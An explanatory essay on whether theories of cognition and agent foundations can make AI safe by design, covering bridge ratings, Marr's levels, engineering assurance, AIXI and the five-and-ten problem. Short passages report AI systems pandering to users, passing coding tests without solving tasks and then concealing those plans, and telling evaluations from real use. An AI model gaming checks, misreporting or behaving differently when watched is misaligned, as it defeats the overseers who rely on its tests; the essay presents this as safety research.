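# Can understanding cognition yield AI systems that are safe by design?

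## What "understanding cognition" and "safe by design" mean

Most AI safety research involves improving, testing or guarding the kinds of systems companies now build, to keep them from causing harm. Some researchers would rather start with a theory of how minds work, whether human minds or reasoning in general, and derive from it systems that are safe because of how they are built. Others answer that developers train today's systems instead of designing them, so even a correct theory of minds might not describe those systems.

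The first group hopes for something like a bridge's load rating. US federal regulations (eCFR) define this rating as an analysis of the traffic load a bridge can safely carry. Engineers make the analysis from the bridge plans and supplement it with inspection findings, so they don't have to send ever heavier trucks across to find the limit. The calculation also covers loads that nobody tries, since a bridge that can carry thirty tonnes can carry twenty-nine.

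Large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not allow that sort of inference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29. GPT-4's successors are far more capable, but their makers still find gaps of this kind mostly by running the models on samples and checking the output.

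### How training produces a network

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. Numbers that represent text, images or other data pass through layers of simple units, and each connection between units multiplies the number passing along it by another number, called a weight. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and large models have billions of them. Developers choose the layout of the formula, but training sets the values of the parameters.

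Training requires a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output was on a given example. For a language model the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. If *p* was 0.99 the loss is about 0.01; if *p* was 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then computes, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step that way:

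θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of parameters, L is the average loss over a batch of examples, ∇L is the slope of that loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A second stage usually includes reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' judgments or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Neither the loss nor the reward specifies how to do well. The result is a learned system, whose behaviour comes from parameters adjusted in training rather than from rules its makers wrote. Ku and colleagues remark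 that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand".

### Three objects of understanding

Understanding a mind, in the sense that matters for safety, means being able to explain how it produces its behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in untested conditions. This definition does not specify whose mind is to be understood.

"Understanding cognition" can mean understanding human cognition, ideal reasoning, or the inner workings of a particular trained network. Psychologists and neuroscientists study human cognition. They have found, for instance, that people more readily accept an argument as valid when they agree with its conclusion. Cognitive emulation, a proposal to build AI that solves problems by human-like steps its makers understand, draws on this kind of knowledge. Theories of ideal reasoning describe mathematically what a reasoner ought to conclude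 or choose, given its evidence and aims. A person who reasons badly does not refute them. For example, probability theory requires that the probabilities of an event and of its opposite sum to 1, whatever anyone believes. Agent foundations, the search for mathematical accounts of goals, reasoning and decision in agents of any construction, is part of this study. Interpretability research studies the inner workings of a particular trained network.

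Knowing one of these does not automatically mean knowing another. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability judgments violate the rules of probability theory in ways that resemble human errors. On that task, a theory of human judgment describes the network better than a theory of ideal judgment. In a study of choices between gambles, however, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering chose almost perfectly rationally, while models that answered immediately chose noisily and sometimes ignored the probabilities. The theory that fits best can therefore change with the task, and even with how a user asks the question.

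Transfer, as used here, is the step from a theory about one class of minds to a justified claim about a particular learned system. A test from child psychology shows how it can go wrong. A character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside. Psychologists take success as a sign that the child can keep track of other people's beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount how the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave such tests to GPT-3.5, which passed, and then made the bag transparent. The character could now see the popcorn, but the model often failed to take this into account when predicting what the character would believe. A later study found that many of these errors arose because the model did not work out what follows from the bag being transparent, and that many went away when the prompt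 spelled this out. The model may therefore have had some capacity to represent beliefs, but its pass on the original test did not justify predicting that it would also handle the transparent bag, as a child's pass would.

### Marr's three levels

A single mind can also be understood in different ways. In his book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information, and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

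The computational level is the highest, and it describes what the device computes and why. The register adds, which is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, however the register works inside. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and how the device represents its data. A register that uses Arabic numerals may add the rightmost digits first and carry, but one that uses Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The third level is the hardware. A child with a pencil and a register full of transistors can follow the same procedure on very different hardware.

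Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, he and Poggio set out an earlier version of the scheme for the nervous system, with four levels that they called "nearly independent". Their work on stereo vision, the perception of depth with two eyes, supports this. Experiments on perception convinced them that the brain does not use their first algorithm but uses something close to their second, yet their theory of what the brain computes stayed the same, so they had understood the task even while they were wrong about the procedure. It is also possible to study the mechanism without understanding the task. Marr wrote that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand the flight of birds from feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

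Trained networks are an odd case on this scheme because so much about them is known. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know the hardware, know the sequence of matrix multiplications that turns input into output, and wrote the training objective themselves. Yet researchers fail to predict many of a model's abilities from these facts. The missing knowledge is mostly at the algorithmic level, since training produces an algorithm without any description of how it works. The matrix multiplications have the same form whatever values the parameters take, so knowing them is a bit like knowing a computer's instruction set without knowing which program is running.

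Knowledge of the top level can still predict how a system will behave in untried conditions. Before the letter-counting result, Thomas McCoy and colleagues had argued from the training objective that a model which learns to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and 30 is more common in writing than 29. The same reasoning held for a simple cipher, where GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. But this reasoning predicts only a tendency, not the answer in any particular case, so it can't support the kind of certification an engineer gives a bridge.

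Hand-written rules don't guarantee understanding either. People wrote every line of early AI programs, but Marr complained that often nobody could tell whether a program would handle a particular case except by running it.

### Design, training, testing and restraint

A system is safe by design if it is safe because of known features of how it is built, and not only because it passed tests or because someone watches and restrains it. Suppose a chatbot gives no help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon. Its developers may have rewarded refusals until refusing became the likely output, which is safety by training. A separate filter may intercept the request, which is outside restraint. Testers may have tried a thousand such requests without success, which gives some evidence about the chatbot but doesn't change it. Confidence rests on the design only in a fourth case, where the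 developers built the chatbot without the relevant knowledge and can show why it cannot acquire or reconstruct that knowledge.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, sorts safety research into assessment, development and control. The borders are not perfectly sharp. Song, Xue and colleagues note that an external filter can count as development or as control, depending on whether one treats it as part of the system. They use "guaranteed safety by design" for programmes that aim to build systems guaranteed to meet their specification, either with certainty or with a known probability. In mid-2025 they judged that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

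Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, offer a more detailed classification. They separate "forward alignment", which tries to make the system itself safe through training or design, from "backward alignment", which uses monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls to limit the harm from imperfect systems. They divide forward alignment into four families. The first trains models on feedback from people or other AI systems. The second, scalable oversight, tries to let weaker supervisors judge stronger systems, for example by having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human. The third reads and alters a network's internal activity. The fourth, safety by design, is distinguished by its aim of principled guarantees. They observe that most safety-by-design proposals either avoid neural networks or depart a long way from the standard method of training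 them, because it is hard to prove anything about the safety of neural networks.

The only design of this kind that Dung and Mai analyse is Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals. It still uses neural networks but changes what they learn to do. Dung and Mai judge it the only one of the seven techniques in the survey that does not depend on how training for good behaviour generalises to new situations. They also expect such systems to be substantially less capable than conventional ones for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a reason not to build them. These judgments are theoretical and concern a single example, so they are weak evidence about the whole family of designs.

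Their definition is narrower than the one above because it requires a guarantee. Cognitive emulation offers no formal proof of safety, but the reason to trust a system would still be how it was built. Other writers use the phrase more loosely. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from the US National Science Foundation, counts adding a safety term to the loss as "design for safety". This report classes that as safety by training, because a loss term doesn't determine what the network learns.

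In practice, developers combine methods so that one might catch what another misses. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures always coincide. The techniques that are easy to add to current training methods share almost all of their weak points. A safe design that failed under different conditions could therefore be valuable even if it were far from perfect. Testing is also becoming less reliable because some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

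### New conditions and explicit requirements

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Song and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive safely among human drivers but is unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave a little differently. Tests estimate how often a system fails in situations drawn from one distribution, *P*, but its users face situations drawn from another, *Q*. The test results put no limit on the failure rate under *Q* without a further assumption about how *P* and *Q* are related.

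An account of the mechanism can supply that connection. Marr describes work by Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio on how a housefly steers towards a moving object. The steering depends on the angle at which the target appears and how fast that angle changes, with built-in constants that suit another fly a few inches away. An observer who knows this can work out, without a trial, that a fly chasing an elephant a hundred yards away will fail to intercept it. The theory lets the observer predict where the fly's competence ends, though it does not make the fly any better at the task.

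A specification is an explicit statement of what a system must and must not do. Engineers ask two questions about it, which Song and colleagues phrase as "did I build the system right?" (verification) and "did I build the right system?" (validation). A reward function is often used in place of a specification, but it is a poor substitute. A chatbot rewarded in training for answers that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. In another case in the same document, an AI system found ways to pass the tests that scored its programming work without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to form plans to do this, it learned to conceal them.

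Bengio and colleagues distinguish goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. In goal misspecification, the objective that developers wrote down is a poor proxy for what they meant. Better wording can fix this. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but leads to unintended behaviour on new data. This can happen even when the objective is flawless, because several goals may produce identical behaviour in training and differ only after a distribution shift.

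### The chain from theory to safe system

A theory of cognition can lead to a safe machine only if the theory is true, the design follows from it, the system matches the design, and the specification is worth meeting.

Theories of cognition sometimes turn out to be false. Marr proposed a way for neurons in the retina to carry out a computation involved in colour vision, but by the time he wrote *Vision* he no longer believed the analysis was correct. Even a true theory may not determine a design. Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar concerns the structure of English sentences, and Marr insisted that finding a procedure to recover that structure is a separate task. Similarly, a theory of what an ideal reasoner would conclude does not by itself specify how to build a machine that reaches those conclusions.

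Bridge engineers must establish that a bridge matches its design and make sure it continues to. The U.S. Department of Transportation lets them assign a load rating from the design calculations only if, among other conditions, the builders followed the plans and nothing has since happened to the structure or its loading that could bring the rating below the design load. If any condition ever fails, the department requires them to determine the rating by other methods. The match between a learned system and its design is in doubt from the start, because the developers' plans cover the architecture, the data and the loss but not the parameters that produce the behaviour.

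The specification can fail even when everything that precedes it is sound. Dung and Mai warn that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow, in which case a system could provably satisfy it and still cause a catastrophe the definition left out.

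## The argument that safety requires understanding the design

People who want AI to be safe by design usually start from the limits of testing. Their argument, which no single author puts in quite this form, has four premises:

1. A very capable AI will meet conditions that nobody can safely test beforehand.
2. Some failures in those conditions are irreversible.
3. Only a model of how the system works can justify predictions about conditions outside the tests.
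4. People can obtain such a model.

The last premise gives researchers something to work on. Without it, the argument would only be a reason not to build the AI. The conclusion is about what an AI's makers are entitled to believe. An AI that nobody understands might behave well, but its makers would have no good reason to expect that in advance.

### How engineers build things that must work the first time

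Some engineers already build for conditions they can't reproduce. From 2015 to 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues worked on guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and on a component of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. His *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) describes how they built for such conditions.

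The team building a component for a solar probe began by establishing what it had to do and what temperatures, vibrations, loads and adversaries it would face. They then modeled everything from the tolerances of single parts to the performance of the whole device, including how likely each part was to fail and what would follow. They designed tests to produce many measurements and compared these with the models' predictions, because a mismatch would reveal something the models had left out even if the device survived. Normally they would finish with realistic full-scale trials, but they couldn't run one inside the Sun's atmosphere, so they relied on the models for the last step. The component worked. This is one success among an unknown number of projects, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

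Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out the process for critical systems such as aircraft flight control in eight steps. To build an autopilot, engineers have to:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the crew and how often each sensor fails.
2. State what the autopilot must achieve, such as holding altitude within a given range, without saying how.
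3. Look for hazards, meaning circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Write safety requirements, which include acceptable failure rates and rules such as that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Validate those requirements by checking that they deal with every hazard, including any that the safety measures themselves create.
6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
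7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that all of this is enough, to help regulators decide whether to let the aircraft fly.

The "specification" in step 6 describes a mechanism, while a specification of what a system must and must not do belongs to steps 2 and 4.

A learned system causes difficulties at nearly every step. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, which makes it hard to describe the environment, find the hazards or write the requirements. Verification is also hard. Engineers show that an autopilot meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, but Bloomfield and Rushby call such understanding "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". An engineer can trace what the autopilot's code will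 do when a sensor fails, but training produces no readable code. AI developers therefore treat the network as a black box and test it with random inputs or red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that such methods "deliver very low confidence".

Engineers may also have to show that the worst failures have a probability of less than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours of testing is e^(−λ*T*). This drops to 5% when λ*T* is about 3, so testers who see no failures can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*T*. To reach 10⁻⁹, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A million copies of an AI running in parallel could get through those hours in about four months, but the result would hold only for conditions like the ones in the test.

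### Conditions that nobody can test beforehand

Byrnes expects companies to want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do what the most capable people do, including founding a business and running it for years without supervision. Once many such systems are inventing technologies and making decisions too fast for people to check, some will have a chance to gain power that nobody could take back. A laboratory cannot safely give a system a real chance of this kind to test how it would respond. It can simulate one, but a capable system may recognise the simulation, as some models already recognise evaluations.

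The system itself also changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this point in his 2016 talk *AI Alignment*. Even if an AI's surroundings stay the same, an upgrade that lets it find strategies it previously missed can undermine earlier test results, just as a distribution shift does.

One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that engineers could still aim for a very high success rate on narrow tasks, such as 99.99%. Byrnes replied that this is like making a car safe at low speed on a warm, dry, indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain.

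A more serious objection is that AI improves gradually. Each new system differs only a little from one that people have already used, so developers can correct mistakes as they go. Byrnes answers that, however slowly capabilities grow, developers must at some point move from a safe test to a world with millions of powerful AIs. Similarly, someone who fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere gains little by first testing one with a tenth of the yield, and then one with two tenths.

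The comparison somewhat understates the case for gradual progress. A small bomb might give no warning of what a large one would do, whereas many faults in AI systems appear in mild forms first. Deployment can be gradual too, with a hundred AI-run companies before there are a million. Whether this is enough depends on the kind of failure. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which a driver may not notice until it is needed. Similarly, a refinery valve stuck open may cause no trouble until someone has to cut off the fuel to a furnace.

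Gradual progress exposes obvious failures while they are small. It would not expose an AI that behaved well only because it couldn't yet get away with behaving badly, since such an AI would look the same at every step until the last. The claim that some decisive conditions can't be tested is therefore secure if AI systems can fail in this hidden way, but much weaker otherwise.

### Irreversible failures and the example of steam

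Yudkowsky also compared advanced AI to a space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software, but if a fault stops it from receiving updates, they have lost it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that none of the difficulties he lists is impossible to overcome, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He is pessimistic because he believes people won't get those retries.

Theory has often come after the technology it explains. In 2017 the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi gave a conference talk comparing his field to alchemy, because its practitioners used methods they couldn't explain. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have almost always preceded the theory behind them, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He added that the field had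 once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, not mathematics for its own sake.

VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes a critic, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who rejects LeCun's examples because, he says, such engineering relied on natural science whose mechanisms people already understood. That is mostly wrong for steam, at least, because the laws of thermodynamics emerged only after a long and confused period of experiments with engines (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

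But LeCun was defending the field's record of making things work, and steam engines worked long before they were safe. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, tells the story in a 1992 essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's engines used low-pressure steam, and he opposed higher pressures because of the danger of explosion. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which soon powered steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers added safety valves and lead plugs designed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson attributes this mainly to engineers' poor understanding of what happened inside a boiler. Making high-pressure engines safe required deeper science than the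 rudimentary knowledge that had been enough for low-pressure ones.

Boilers exploded partly out of ignorance and partly because owners and operators had financial reasons to override the safety devices. A US law of 1852 did much to reduce steamboat accidents. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Engineers in both countries had access to the same science by then, so the difference probably owes more to Britain's stricter enforcement of standards than to any gap in knowledge.

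This slow learning was possible because each explosion left a society able to investigate it. For AI, the argument requires only a small chance of a failure that leaves no one able to investigate. The engineer who wrote for MIRI recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above three in a million. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Those estimates are opinions with no track record, but they would still exceed Compton's limit if they were ten thousand times too high.

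### Whether prediction needs a model of the mechanism

Compton's colleagues settled the question about the atmosphere by calculation. They knew the physics well enough to rule out a catastrophe they could not safely test for. A similar argument shows that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb, because by design its core does not contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this much stronger than arguing that a core with enough material would be very unlikely to reach an explosive arrangement.

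Testing a system without understanding its design can mislead. *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits lacked the capacitors a human designer would have used. Its tracks acted as a radio antenna, and it amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. The circuit would pass any test of its output on the laboratory bench but would stop working if the computer were removed. Testing in a simulator would not have revealed the problem unless the programmers had thought to include radio reception.

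Still, safety doesn't always require a model of every component. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing a guard around a poorly understood component. The guard is a simpler system that engineers can verify thoroughly, and it checks the component's behaviour while it runs. Similarly, operators can keep a reactor safe by keeping a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, within known limits, though it took nuclear physics to work out those limits. The engineers still need a model, but it can be a model of the guard and the surroundings. This approach suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. It is hard to see what operators could monitor to keep an AI that runs a company safe, because a brilliant strategy and a disastrous one may look alike for months.

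Understanding the mechanism is also not enough. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS that could push the nose down based on readings from one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the crashes to a failure of requirements validation, because the requirements did not address the likelihood and hazards of a single-sensor fault. They write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from faulty verification, and that all the failures trace back to the requirements or to the descriptions of environment and hazard that the requirements depend on.

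This limits what a theory of cognition could achieve, because developers could understand an AI completely and still ask it for the wrong thing. But it doesn't make the theory unnecessary. Faulty verification causes no crashes in aviation partly because the industry verifies its software so carefully, with expensive code reviews and testing. Builders of learned systems face the same difficulty with requirements, and also a verification problem that aviation has largely solved. Even with formal proof, they would still have to work on the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby find that proposals for guaranteed safe AI cover only three of the eight steps.

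### Whether people can obtain such a model

In MIRI's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), Yudkowsky imagines a world where people fly aircraft but know neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, proposes pointing a rocket at the Moon and steering along the way. Beth, a researcher, answers that nobody yet knows what path leads to the Moon, and that steering fins may stop working high up. She studies how fast a cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Newton's laws give the answer in one line. Gravity must supply the acceleration that circular motion requires, so *g* = *v*²/*R*, and *v* is about 7.9 kilometres per second.

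Beth knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, but she takes the failure to solve the cannonball problem as a bad sign, because anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find that problem easy. She holds that a rocket might work in real life only if its designers can explain rigorously why it should work in principle.

The analogy is persuasive partly because the reader already knows that rockets obey simple laws, but nobody knows whether minds do. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), disputes Yudkowsky's choice of comparisons more generally. Yudkowsky often likens AI safety to computer security, where engineers must assume a clever attacker. Pope replies that a network in training faces no comparable adversary and that most fields don't work like security. He thinks raising children is a better comparison.

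MIRI's other main example is historical. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the automaton, but his reasoning was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess player can choose among many moves. In 1950 Claude Shannon published a method by which a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly. It assigns a value *V* to every position *p*:

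- if the game is over at *p*, *V*(*p*) is 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win;
- if White is to move, *V*(*p*) is the highest value among the positions White can reach;
- if Black is to move, *V*(*p*) is the lowest value among the positions Black can reach.

With unlimited computing power, a chess program could work backwards from the ends of all possible games and always pick the move with the best value for its side. No real computer can search that many games, so Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched only part of the tree of possible games and estimated the rest. Soares concludes that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with a computer the size of Jupiter is missing concepts and isn't ready to write the practical program. He adds that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before there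 were computers to apply it to.

These examples are successes, and Soares doesn't count the failed attempts to develop theory in advance. Chess was also a favourable case because its rules and its definition of winning were exact long before Shannon. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* suggested that unlimited computing power might even make the problem of safe AI harder, because a machine that can look very far ahead has to judge far more complicated futures, and defining a good one becomes nearly impossible.

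Byrnes sees a similar difficulty in writing requirements. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had called for specifications hundreds of pages long, with acceptable error rates for each area of use. Byrnes asks what such a document could contain for an AI that founds and builds a company as Jeff Bezos built Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist, and the AI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

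One could list only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that an AI that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes, and that an AI that obeys its spirit would need no rule beyond "Don't do bad things." The second claim goes too far, because well-meaning people still consult laws when their good intentions don't determine where the boundaries lie. Another reader of the essay observed that AI companies already write long specifications of this sort for their chatbots. But Byrnes is right that writing the list does not give an AI the disposition to follow it. He supposes that a specification for AGI would have to describe its motives, and says he doesn't know how to write one or test a system against it.

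Byrnes thinks this kind of understanding is essential but says that researchers are not "anywhere close" to it. The engineer who wrote for MIRI estimates that a fundamental science of cognition might make catastrophe ten to a hundred times less likely if developers used it, but doubts that anyone will master the science within a few years.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the dangerous failures would stay hidden until it was too late to correct them, and whether people can develop a theory before they build the systems that require it. People who expect early and mild warnings can reasonably rely on trial and error, with guards and good regulation. Those who expect neither warnings nor a theory in time are left with the engineer's recommendation of an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

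## Theories of ideal reasoning as a basis for design

For most of its history, MIRI tried to develop the missing theory itself. Its research belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents in general. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as learning to design agents that "behave as intended even in situations never envisioned by the programmers".

To prove that a design meets this standard, an engineer would first need exact definitions of what it means for a machine to have a goal, believe something, make a decision or defer to correction. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on such definitions, informally described an agent in an interview with Will Petillo as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. This description covers people, aliens and machines. In her research programme,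 she aims to express it mathematically and work out what follows.

### Expected utility and AIXI

The usual starting point is expected utility. A utility function *U* gives each outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it, and the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

The sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*. *U* defines the agent's goal and P its beliefs. The formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from.

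Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that starts by considering every environment a computer program could simulate. It gives each environment ν an initial weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI discards the environments that conflict with its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across the rest.

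No computer can run AIXI, but like Shannon's unlimited chess player, it gives an exact answer to a previously vague question. It is also relevant to safety. Kosoy says that seeing goals and agents as mathematical objects convinced her that an AI could be far more capable than people without caring about anything they value.

### Agents that are part of their world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains what AIXI leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy's game is real life. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, is made of the same material, and can change her own brain.

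AIXI's mathematical guarantees assume that the true environment is one of those it considers. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the environments the first one considers, so the guarantees no longer apply.

Demski and Garrabrant trace several open problems to this situation. Emmy needs a way to learn about the world even when none of her hypotheses is exactly true. If she builds a smarter successor, or makes herself smarter, she needs grounds for trusting the result. She may also create a subsystem in her own mind that works against her goals. For example, if she wants to save the world and sets up a subsystem to make money for it, the subsystem might suggest plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world.

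People and computer programs act inside the world without a theory of how they do it. The lack of a theory matters to someone who wants a guarantee, because a proof about Alexei may not hold for Emmy.

### The five-and-ten problem

Emmy also needs to work out what would happen if she acted differently. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent whose only goal is to get as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but a general rule that makes it do so is hard to write.

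The expected-utility formula uses P(*o* | *a*), which equals P(*o* and *a*) divided by P(*a*), so it is undefined when P(*a*) is zero. An agent that knows its own program may be able to predict that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, and the formula cannot be used to evaluate that action.

Suppose the agent uses logical proof instead. It knows its own source code, and it knows that it will receive whatever amount it takes. Its program has three instructions:

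1. Search for a long time for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*.
2. If the search succeeds, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, explains why. In the theorem's notation, □P means "P is provable". If a formal system can prove □P → P, meaning "if P is provable then P is true", it can prove P itself. A system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can prove anyway, even though □P → P only expresses trust in its own proofs.

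Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then succeeds, so the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so "if I take the $10 I get $0" is true as well.
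5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the agent's source code and the rule about the money, so the agent's formal system can carry it out. The system has proved □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. But the agent goes wrong because it uses a logical "if" to answer a question about what would have happened. More thinking doesn't fix this, and the agent never gets contrary evidence because it never takes the $10.

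*Embedded Agency* considers several repairs. The agent could accept any proof about the two options, search short proofs first, and take whichever bill looks better. This works in the simple case, but in a less predictable world the misleading proof may be the shortest. The agent could also allow for some uncertainty about its own behaviour. But if it would turn right instead of left only because of a damaged circuit, it may conclude that turning right is bad because it would be malfunctioning. A third repair makes the agent try each action occasionally so that it learns the real consequences. This requires many similar choices and the freedom to make bad ones, so it doesn't work where a single mistake is irreversible.

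The example of choosing between $5 and $10 tests definitions of rational choice. It shows that a natural definition gives the wrong answer once the agent can reason about itself. A program that only has to prefer $10 to $5 doesn't need this theory, since it can compare the numbers.

### Logical induction

Agents also need beliefs about things they could calculate but haven't yet, such as whether a very large number is prime. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent can't use it to decide what to believe before finishing the calculation. In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues published an algorithm called logical induction for forming such beliefs.

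The logical induction algorithm works like a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement proves true, and its price is the algorithm's probability for that statement. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept underpricing some recognisable class of true statements, a trader could profit without limit by buying them, so it has to learn the pattern. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that its probabilities converge, obey the laws of probability in the limit, and often reflect patterns long before anyone could find the individual proofs.

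This was an advance because it gave a precise standard for reasonable belief under limited computation. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees cover the long run, not any particular day. It also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Once the algorithm assigns a probability near 1 to the agent taking the $10, betting on what happens if the agent takes the $5 can earn almost nothing, so the algorithm's beliefs about that case can stay wrong.

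### The shutdown problem

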